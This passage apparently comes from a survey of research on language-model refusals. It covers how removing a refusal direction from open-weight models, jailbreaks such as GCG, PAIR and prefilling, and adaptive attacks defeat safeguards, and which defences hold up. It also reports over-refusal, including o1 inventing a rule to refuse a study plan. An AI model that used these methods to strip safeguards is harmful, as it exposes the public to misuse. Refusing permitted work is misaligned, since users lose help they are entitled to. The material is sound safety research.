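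A cone might still be one mechanism that shows up in several directions. The right angles between the *b*s do not rule this out, because later layers transform the activations non-linearly. When the researchers removed one direction, another at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers. They therefore adopted a stricter test: two directions count as independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly passed this test and still controlled refusal, though each new one worked less well than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together was more effective than removing the original direction.

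Even if several independent directions contribute to refusal, removing one could stop it if refusal requires a combined signal above some threshold and that direction supplies a large part of the signal. The experiments did not test this explanation. The researchers also optimised all their directions towards the same example replies, which they note may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

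*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds were more similar to each other than to refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model could not do. But steering the model along any of these directions gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core of internal features, while features specific to each category shape the style of the refusal. This suggests that a single direction can control refusal fairly well even though it is a rather poor description of how the model represents refusal.

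### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by comparing activations at the last word of the user's request with activations at the end of the prompt, after the special tokens that close the user's turn. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, in which it had accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the activations for these cases grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model refused.

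The researchers found a harmfulness direction in the activations at the end of the request. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request made the model refuse, so they needed another test to distinguish the two. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers said that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by directly producing the words models use to refuse.

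This means that a jailbroken model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern for some jailbreak prompts, and *HARC* (2026) found that it depends on the attack. The DAN role play weakened only the refusal signal, while PAIR prompts weakened only the harmfulness signal. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code, weakened both. These differences may partly explain why probes that Kirch and colleagues trained on some attacks did poorly on others. With DAN and PAIR, both signals came back strongly once the reply was under way, but by then the model was committed to answering. This fits the evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

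The harmfulness signal also barely changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. They used the signal to build a detector that recognised 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model. A developer could use such a detector on its own servers, but someone running a downloaded model could ignore it.

### Removing refusal for one topic

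If refusals differ by topic, an attacker could potentially remove some and keep the rest. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. They estimated the refusal direction from cybersecurity requests alone and removed it from Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The table gives the share of requests the model refused.

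| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 100% | 7% |
| Privacy violation | 100% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 100% | 56% |
| Violence | 100% | 75% |
| Misinformation | 100% | 88% |
| Explicit content | 100% | 100% |

The separation was far from complete, since the model also stopped refusing more than half of the requests about privacy. It was weaker still on a second set of requests, drawn from public benchmarks, where refusals fell from 88% to 51% for cybercrime, from 98% to 74% for misinformation, and from 100% to 88% for chemical and biological topics. Kimi K2 was also the only one of 24 models in which refusals fell clearly more for the target topic than for every other topic. Averaged over all 24, the edit affected misinformation most, even though it targeted cybersecurity. All these figures come from counting stock refusal phrases.

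### Is removal getting harder?

The same study found large differences between models that size did not explain. The type of safety training and the architecture were better predictors. Mistral Large and GLM 4.7 resisted the edit, while Phi-4-mini and Llama Maverick lost refusals on every topic. But resistance to one standard method is weak evidence that a model's refusals are secure, since the method may just be a poor fit for that model.

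Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, adapted the method to GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model released with 320 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Most earlier evidence came from models without this structure and with at most about 70 billion parameters.

Removing a single direction still reduced refusals on all seven sets of harmful requests, by between 41 and 89 percentage points. The largest fall was from 97% to 8%. Scores on four tests of ability did not change detectably, although the margin of error on one would allow a loss of 3.7 points. Removing a random direction left refusals almost unchanged, so the effect did not come from disturbing the weights in general.

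Refusal in this model did not depend on any one part of the network. When Shi and colleagues divided the relevant weights into three groups, editing one group alone lowered refusals by 1.6 to 14.8 points, while editing all three lowered them by 77.6 points. Like the earlier work on weights, this result suggests that refusal can be simple to describe in the activations even when many weights contribute to it.

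The edited model still refused some requests. On one of the sets, it refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% about sexual content and 48% about hate and harassment, but only 15% about illegal goods and services. On another, it refused 16% of requests about chemical and biological topics and none about cybercrime. When the researchers removed up to 12 dimensions fitted to the three most resistant topics, between 20% and 47% of those refusals remained in each attempt. The researchers do not know what produces the remaining refusals, which are rarest in areas such as hacking and biology, where developers worry most about misuse.

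*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared newer open models with their predecessors across five pairs, measuring refusals on 972 harmful requests after several kinds of edit. Some edits removed one or more refusal directions. Another kind adjusted the weights until the model's internal outputs for harmful requests resembled those for harmless ones, without looking for a direction. The table shows differences in percentage points, where a positive number means that the newer model kept more of its refusals than the older one.

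| Older and newer model | Direction-based edits, average | Optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Removal did not consistently become harder, and much of the variation could be chance. When Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the refusal rates typically changed by about 9 points, and the 14.2-point difference in the last row disappeared. Only the 36.9-point increase for OLMo's direction-based edits clearly exceeded this noise. Some newer models also refused more requests before any edit, so the edits had more refusals to remove.

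For every newer model, at least one edit reduced refusals from between 74% and 90% to 18% or less, and an attacker can choose whichever edit works best. Edited versions that other people had already published were sometimes even more compliant. One such copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's most compliant version. So although newer models may resist a particular method, none of these resisted all of them.

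### Defences against removal

Developers can try to make the direction harder to find or less important. Young reports results from several earlier attempts. Training a model while simulating the removal of its refusal direction cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. Training on longer refusals, which spread the signal over more tokens, limited the drop in refusals to at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models. Training a false direction into the model, so that the attacker removes the wrong one, cut the success rate from 88.7% to 18%, but Russinovich points out that an attacker who estimated the direction again raised it to 65%. Defences designed against fine-tuning did little. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker who could pick the best of 96 attempts still had success rates of 79–98%, against 99% with no defence.

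*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) proposes disguising the refusal direction by editing the weights so that a layer writes a random vector, the alias, in its place. The method then adjusts the later layers to respond to the alias as they did to the original. The model should behave as before, but comparing average activations should no longer reveal a clear direction.

Truong measured refusal with a score on which higher numbers mean more refusal. On Llama 3 8B, the score after an attack was 7.85 with aliases and 5.69 without, compared with 10.03 for the original model before any attack. Adding aliases lowered performance on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by less than 1.5 percentage points. On Gemma 2 9B, aliases raised the score after an attack from −16.01 to −1.31, still far below the original 7.12, and reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 56.2%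 to 33.6%. Truong recalculated the direction on the protected models before attacking them, but did not test an attack designed to find the aliases. The defence is also useless if the unprotected weights have ever been public.

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the resulting answers unreliable. The training simulates this removal and teaches the model to answer hazardous requests fluently but with a critical element wrong, such as a quantity or the order of the steps. Other parts of the training keep the unedited model refusing hazardous requests and answering harmless ones normally.

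Russinovich first used a harmless marker phrase to test whether a model can learn behaviour that appears only after someone edits its weights. A model trained under simulated removal of the direction produced the phrase in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and 99.98% after it. A model with ordinary training produced it in 78.31% of replies before the attack and 0.14% after.

The full method met its targets on seven of eight models. After an attack, 51–90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. A judge that checks only for compliance would have missed the difference. On one benchmark, the defended and undefended versions of Qwen3-14B got similar scores for answer quality (0.74 and 0.79). Among the answers that looked good, 98% of the defended model's were fatally flawed,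 compared with 38% of the undefended model's.

An attacker can recover some correct answers by asking many times and combining the replies. With 64 replies to each of 24 requests, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning with hazardous answers from another model also weakened the defence, cutting the rate of fatal flaws on Qwen3-14B from 83% to 30%. The defence has no effect on ordinary jailbreak prompts, because they don't change the weights.

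Deliberately wrong answers also carry risks. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might be more hazardous than a correct answer, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs. People who download an edited model for legitimate work could also unknowingly receive false answers that are stated confidently. Even without an attack, one of the models gave wrong laboratory values about 5 percentage points more often than before. Russinovich concludes that safe deployment would need better control over what the false answers contain.

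### The position of open-weight models

Customers of a closed model can't make these edits because they don't have the weights. Once the weights are public, users can switch off any filters, and the developer can't monitor their use of the model or recall the copies. Publishing a better-protected version does not help against an attacker who keeps the old one. The safeguards in the weights at release therefore have to last as long as anyone wants to use the model.

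The risk grows as the models become more capable. According to *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months in August 2025. A year later, Russinovich described Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as approaching the strongest closed models.

All the defences above leave dangerous knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep it out by filtering the pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents. The researchers discarded all of these in the stricter version, while in the other a small classifier reviewed some of them and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for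 training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier defences, added after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Removing a refusal direction should not help an attacker either, because the filtered models have little dangerous knowledge to recover.

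Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt or through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this problem. But no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to the strongest models. The unfiltered model answered only about half of the biology questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data. Filtering should work better for specialised knowledge than for skills such as finding software flaws, which overlap heavily with ordinary programming. It has to happen before training, so it cannot protect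 models that people have already downloaded.

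## Can training make the model itself resist?

Filtering pretraining data keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model. Developers who already have a trained model, or who want it to keep that knowledge, can try to make its refusals harder to bypass. Their methods have included training on preferences, training on attacks, disrupting the internal representations behind harmful answers, and teaching models to reason about safety rules.

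### Examples and preferences

The usual methods of safety fine-tuning may not protect models equally well against attack. Meade and colleagues compared models that had preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, with models trained only to imitate written replies. They made one of the imitation-trained models by fine-tuning a base Llama 2 model on replies from Llama 2 Chat. On plain harmful requests, this copy was almost as safe as the preference-trained models. But suffixes optimized with 100 steps of GCG raised the imitation-trained models' rates of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points, while having no effect on Llama 2 Chat.

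One possible explanation is that preference training also uses rejected replies, so it makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. But when Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice on the same dataset, once by imitation and once by direct preference optimisation, GCG broke both versions equally easily. They suspect that the model was too small or had too little data for preference training to work well. Developers had also tested several of the robust models extensively with human attackers, which may have made them more robust.

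Stronger attacks reduce the advantage. The gradient-free search in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* succeeded about twice as often as GCG on Llama 2, and prefilling the first few tokens of the response often jailbroke Llama 2 Chat. Preference training seems to have made it harder for GCG to get the model to start complying, but the model was still vulnerable once its response began that way.

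### Training on attacks

Adversarial training uses attacks as training data. In its full form, it solves

min over θ of E[ max over *t* in T of L(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the model, θ its weights, *x* a request and *y* the desired reply, such as a refusal. T is a set of ways to alter the request, and E is the average over training examples. The inner step searches for the alteration that gives the highest loss L, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

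Developers must choose which attacks to train a model against, but they cannot know every possible attack in advance, as Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. For images, they can define the attacks as all sufficiently small changes to the pixels, but the protection is still incomplete. The best image classifier the paper cites labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and 71% of attacked ones.

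R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B trained against GCG, shows what happens when T is too narrow. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG succeeded on R2D2 only 7.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% on the ordinary chat version of Mistral. But PAIR still succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 69.5% on the ordinary model, and prefilling succeeded 46.9% of the time. R2D2 also scored 6.00 out of 10 on a test of conversation, while the ordinary model scored 7.60. The two models were also fine-tuned differently in other ways, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

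Latent adversarial training attacks the model through its activations instead of its prompts. Each step uses gradients to find a small change to the residual stream that makes a harmful reply more likely, then trains the model to give a harmless reply despite the change. Searching activations is easier than searching text because activations are continuous. One change to the activations might also have the same effect as many different prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) limits the size of each change, so a prompt that moves the activations further could still succeed.

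A related method simulates removing the refusal direction during training. It made that attack much less successful, but this result covers only the attack simulated in training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) note that adversarial training on images has given meaningful robustness only when the training included a search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack covered by that search.

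### Stopping an answer that has begun

Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that has begun to comply usually continues. Recovery training adds examples of replies that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning models, which learn to recover from unsafe steps in their own chains of thought.

Suppose a model trained to recover has a 20% chance of turning back after each sentence of a ten-sentence harmful answer. It then completes the answer with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. An attacker who samples 20 independent replies still has about a 90% chance of getting at least one complete answer, and the unfinished ones may contain something useful. Prefilling still worked against all the major open-weight models of early 2026, so any recovery training those models had was not enough.

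Circuit breakers, introduced by Zou, Phan and colleagues, aim to disrupt the model's internal processing whenever it produces harmful content. The training uses one set of harmful replies and another of harmless conversations. It compares the activations of the model in training, *h*, with those of a frozen copy, *h*₀, and minimises

c₁ × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)) + c₂ × ‖*h* − *h*₀‖

The first term applies to harmful text. The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so this term turns the model's activations away from those that originally produced the harmful text. The second term applies to harmless text and penalises any change in the activations. Its weight, c₂, is zero at the start of training and equals the first term's weight by the end.

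For models that already refused well, the researchers often trained on the harmful reply without the harmful request, because the request might have triggered the model's refusal mechanism and prevented the activations they wanted to disrupt. Since the training acts on the harmful reply, it should in principle work whatever prompt produced that reply. The table gives the first reported attack success rates.

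| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

Scores on standard ability tests fell by less than 1%. Protection was strongest for the kinds of harm in the training data, so a developer still has to decide in advance which outputs to cover.

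Later attacks removed most of the apparent protection. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) made three simple changes to the attack in the last row of the table, including a different optimiser and several replies per attack, and raised its success rate to 100% on both models. That attack needs direct access to the vectors that represent the input, so it matters mainly for open-weight models. But Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% with ordinary text prompts on the original study's benchmark.

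### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

In most safety training, a model has to infer the rules from examples of good and bad replies. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and has the model write a chain of thought and a reply that apply it. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that follow the policy.

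This training could reduce the gap between the requests a model can interpret and those its safety training covers. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods in ROT13. o1 decodes the request in its chain of thought, notes that the encoding looks like an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses. Safety training does not need to include every cipher if the model can translate the request into plain language before judging it.

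The first results were good. In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reported that the model replied safely to 92.0% of a difficult set of harmful requests, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. Over-refusal did not increase, as o1 answered 94.0% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and GPT-4o answered 92.4%. OpenAI also reported a significant improvement on four sets of known jailbreaks. However, o1 differed from GPT-4o in more than its safety training, and these jailbreaks were not designed to defeat o1.

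Adaptive attackers had more success against o4-mini, a later model in the same series. In the conversations that Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver ran, it resisted better than GPT-4o but far worse than Claude 4 Sonnet.

Small open models have gained less from the method. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning written by larger models. The models learned to reason this way but still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each request, many requests that had first got an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time.

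The unsafe replies stayed closer to what each small model would have written before this training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to pick the safest of the eight replies, choosing the one whose final activations least resembled the original model's. This lowered the attack success rate by an average of 28.2% to 35.4% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge. OpenAI's models learned from reasoning in their own style, so this weakness may be smaller in them.

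*STAIR* (2025) also reproduced deliberative alignment on open models and found that its own method, another form of safety reasoning, resisted jailbreaks better. A comparison by the designers of a rival method is weak evidence, especially since they did not have OpenAI's data and policies.

### Why defences look better than they are

The first tests of a defence often use attacks that predate it. Researchers may reuse a fixed list of prompts that worked on older models, or run GCG with its standard settings and little computing power. A low success rate could then mean that the defence is strong or that nobody has tried hard to break it. For example, the original attack on circuit breakers' input vectors was very sensitive to its learning rate, and a better-tuned version broke the defence completely.

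In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it. Nasr and colleagues describe a general loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the most promising prompts to improve the next round. The proposals can come from gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a search program or a person. They chose whichever source seemed most likely to work on each defence, and put no tight limit on computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

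"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The two defences aimed mainly at jailbreaks, circuit breakers and RPO, both failed. RPO adds protective text to the prompt, and attacks on it succeeded up to 98% of the time. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% under a fixed set of attacks to 96% under adaptive ones. Among the defences with a reported attack success rate, PIGuard, a separate detector, had the lowest, at 71%.

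An attack can be much more effective if the attacker knows how the defence works. Against MELON, which runs a model twice to detect injected instructions, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with it.

Most of the 12 defences were designed for prompt injection, so the results are weaker evidence about refusals. Nasr and colleagues also did not measure how much effort it took to break each defence. A defence that makes an attack take a week instead of a minute could still stop many people, but the attack would count as a success either way. They also tested each defence mainly on its own, while a company might combine several with account monitoring.

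Surviving an automated adaptive attack doesn't prove robustness either. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke all of them. Automated judges can also be wrong, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

### The price in over-refusal

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, even harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured this over-refusal in Llama 3 8B. They sampled 64 replies to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and used three other models to judge which replies were harmful. They kept the prompts that worked some of the time and paired each with one of the model's own safe replies. They then fine-tuned the model on either the half that worked most often or a random half.

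In some runs, the researchers alternated these examples with harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, such as long role plays with an innocent request, and paired those prompts with helpful replies.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Jailbreak success | Refusals of harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
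| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Suppose the model receives 500 harmful jailbreak prompts and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. At these rates, training on the hardest jailbreaks alone would prevent about 47 harmful answers and cause 307 more refusals of harmless requests. Training that also included the harmless examples would prevent 32 harmful answers and cause 133 more refusals.

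The jailbreak examples seem to have caused most of the over-refusal. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals in the third column to only 32.4% and hardly changed refusals in the last column. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, was affected even more. After training on jailbreaks alone, it refused 90–94% of the harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks.

Mixing in harmless examples also removed some of the protection. In a second set of jailbreaks, 3.2% of attempts succeeded against the original 8B model. Training on the hardest jailbreaks alone cut this to 0.3%, but adding harmless examples raised it to 2.9%. The model trained on random jailbreaks and harmless examples was more vulnerable than the original, at 4.4%. None of these attacks had been adapted to the newly trained models.

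How much a defense appears to increase refusals of harmless requests depends on which prompts are tested. Circuit breakers raised Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on harmless requests from ordinary conversations with chatbots. That test may miss most of the increase if, as Gupta and colleagues found for their method, the added refusals occur mainly on unusual prompts.

Models that reason about rules can also over-refuse because they invent a rule. In one example from OpenAI, o1 refused to help write a study plan for a university application because it had concluded in its chain of thought that this would be cheating. An automated monitor flagged invented policies in 91 of about 102,000 replies, so the problem was rare on ordinary prompts. Reasoning also helped o1 avoid some of earlier models' over-refusals. When requests combined text and images, it complied with 96% of the harmless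 ones, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, although its share of safe replies was slightly lower (96% against 99%).

### Does longer reasoning help?

A reasoning model can spend more computation on a difficult request, which could give it more chances to detect a trick. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini by varying how long the models reasoned. On tasks with a clearly correct answer, such as arithmetic problems containing hidden instructions to give a wrong answer, longer reasoning often brought the attacker's success rate close to zero. It also helped against 35 known jailbreak techniques applied to 60 harmful requests.

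Longer reasoning showed little sign of helping the target refuse harmful requests from an adaptive attacker. The attacker, a language model that could revise its prompt up to 25 times, usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what OpenAI's policy prohibits, which longer reasoning can't resolve. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request, so that answering no longer clearly broke the policy, but the automated judge still counted the reply as harmful.

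Human attackers needed more attempts to jailbreak o1-preview when it reasoned for longer, but they still succeeded. Forty testers attacked the model without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest, though each average came from only 20 successful prompts. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

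The evidence from open models is less favourable. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning helped several models resist prompt injection but made little difference to how often they refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit. When the researchers judged the chain of thought instead of the final answer, longer reasoning lowered robustness to harmful requests by 20–40%. A model can work out harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse, but the refusal offers little protection if the user can read the reasoning.

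*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 and found that longer reasoning made jailbreaks more successful. The success rate was lowest with reasoning switched off. On a harder set of jailbreaks, cutting the reasoning from 1,024 tokens to 32 barely lowered the success rate, which dropped sharply only when almost no reasoning was left.

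These differences probably depend on what a model has learned to do while it reasons. OpenAI trained its models to consult safety policies, while a model trained mainly to solve problems may use the extra tokens to work out how to answer a harmful request. *RAPO* (2026) found that safety made up a larger share of the reasoning in successful refusals than in jailbroken replies. This fits the explanation, but a model that was already going to refuse would also write more about safety. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether longer thinking helps a model resist an attack or whether the attack steers the reasoning from the start.

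Reasoning cannot make up for every weakness in how a model processes its input. If a model misreads an image, for example, it reasons from a false description. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that leading models with extra reasoning were less robust to adversarial images than models with adversarial training.

### Are larger models more robust?

Larger models are not reliably better at resisting jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues cite two earlier studies. One found that larger models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not consistently. The other found that models pretrained with more computation tended to be less robust on jailbreak benchmarks.

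Newer comparisons have not settled whether larger models resist jailbreaks better. Gupta and colleagues tested two models before training them further, and jailbreaks succeeded 20.1% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter model and 11.5% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter one. But the two models came from different Llama releases, so size may not explain the gap. Pathmanathan and Huang found that larger teacher models gave safer answers but did not always produce safer students. The UK AI Security Institute has found that more capable models do not necessarily have stronger safeguards. Greater capability can also let a model understand disguised requests that a weaker model could not, as GPT-4 did with requests encoded in Base64.

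## What do filters around the model add?

Filters give the developer another chance to stop harmful answers that safety training fails to prevent. Because a filter doesn't write the replies, the developer can train it heavily on attacks without making the main model worse at conversation. The developer can also retrain just the filter when someone finds a weakness.

### How filters work

An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers. An output filter checks the reply. Chat services usually show each word as the model produces it, so if the filter waited for the complete reply, the user would already have read it. The output filter that Sharma and colleagues built for Anthropic's Claude therefore estimates, after every token, the probability that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

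The researchers trained this filter on replies that each had a single label, harmful or harmless, and added up the errors in its estimates at every token. Early in training, they counted each token's estimate separately, then gradually switched to using the highest estimate so far. This matches how the filter is used, since one high estimate ends the reply.

An activation filter uses numbers that the main model computes anyway. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which estimates the probability of harm at token *t* as

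p_t = σ(w · x_t + b)

Here x_t is the list of activations at that token and σ is the logistic function. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate filter model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Probes are harder to train than this formula suggests, because a harmful conversation often begins like a harmless one. If two conversations share an opening and only one is labelled "harmful", ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate of harm for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could score the shared opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not block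 a reply.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had not used in training. Only about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Kirch and colleagues' probes did much worse on unfamiliar attacks, but they had to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed, while Cunningham and colleagues' probe could also use the reply. Its main weakness was that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

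### Training data from written rules

A filter needs many examples of the text it should block and the text it should allow. Sharma and colleagues generated theirs from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. The constitution on chemical weapons allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals but prohibited help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

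A language model without safety training wrote requests that covered the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers used another model to remove accidental refusals. They then made more examples by paraphrasing the existing ones, translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a language model invent further attacks, and added ordinary harmless text from outside contractors to reduce wrongful blocks.

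A developer can cover a new kind of misuse by changing the rules and generating new data. The filters became more robust with more training data, more kinds of rewriting and larger classifiers. The benefit of larger classifiers fits the argument in *Jailbroken* that safeguards need to be as capable as the model they protect.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic tested an early version by red teaming, in which people attack a system on the developer's behalf. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

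None of the 113 reports testers submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level, but none answered more than five in full detail. The best attacks mainly exploited the automatic grading, for example with replies that gained points by being very long, so the scores probably overstate how useful the answers were. One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak because a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the replies.

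However, this early version was impractical because it blocked about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks this much traffic will stop many attacks even if it is bad at recognizing them.

The researchers also ran a sample of the testers' prompts against several combinations of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
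| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

The rate without safeguards was low, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. The effect of safety training was small partly because the prompts came from people attacking a model that already had safety training.

An improved version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with kinds of jailbreak missing from its training data, the attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. The filters increased the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. But the human testers had not attacked this version, so the best evidence of robustness came from a different system than the evidence that filters add few refusals and relatively little computation.

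### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This helps when a reply looks harmless on its own, but it increased the computation needed by half.

They reduced the compute required by using a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier that needs more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because flagged exchanges only get a second check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, starting with a fast classifier that checks the topic.

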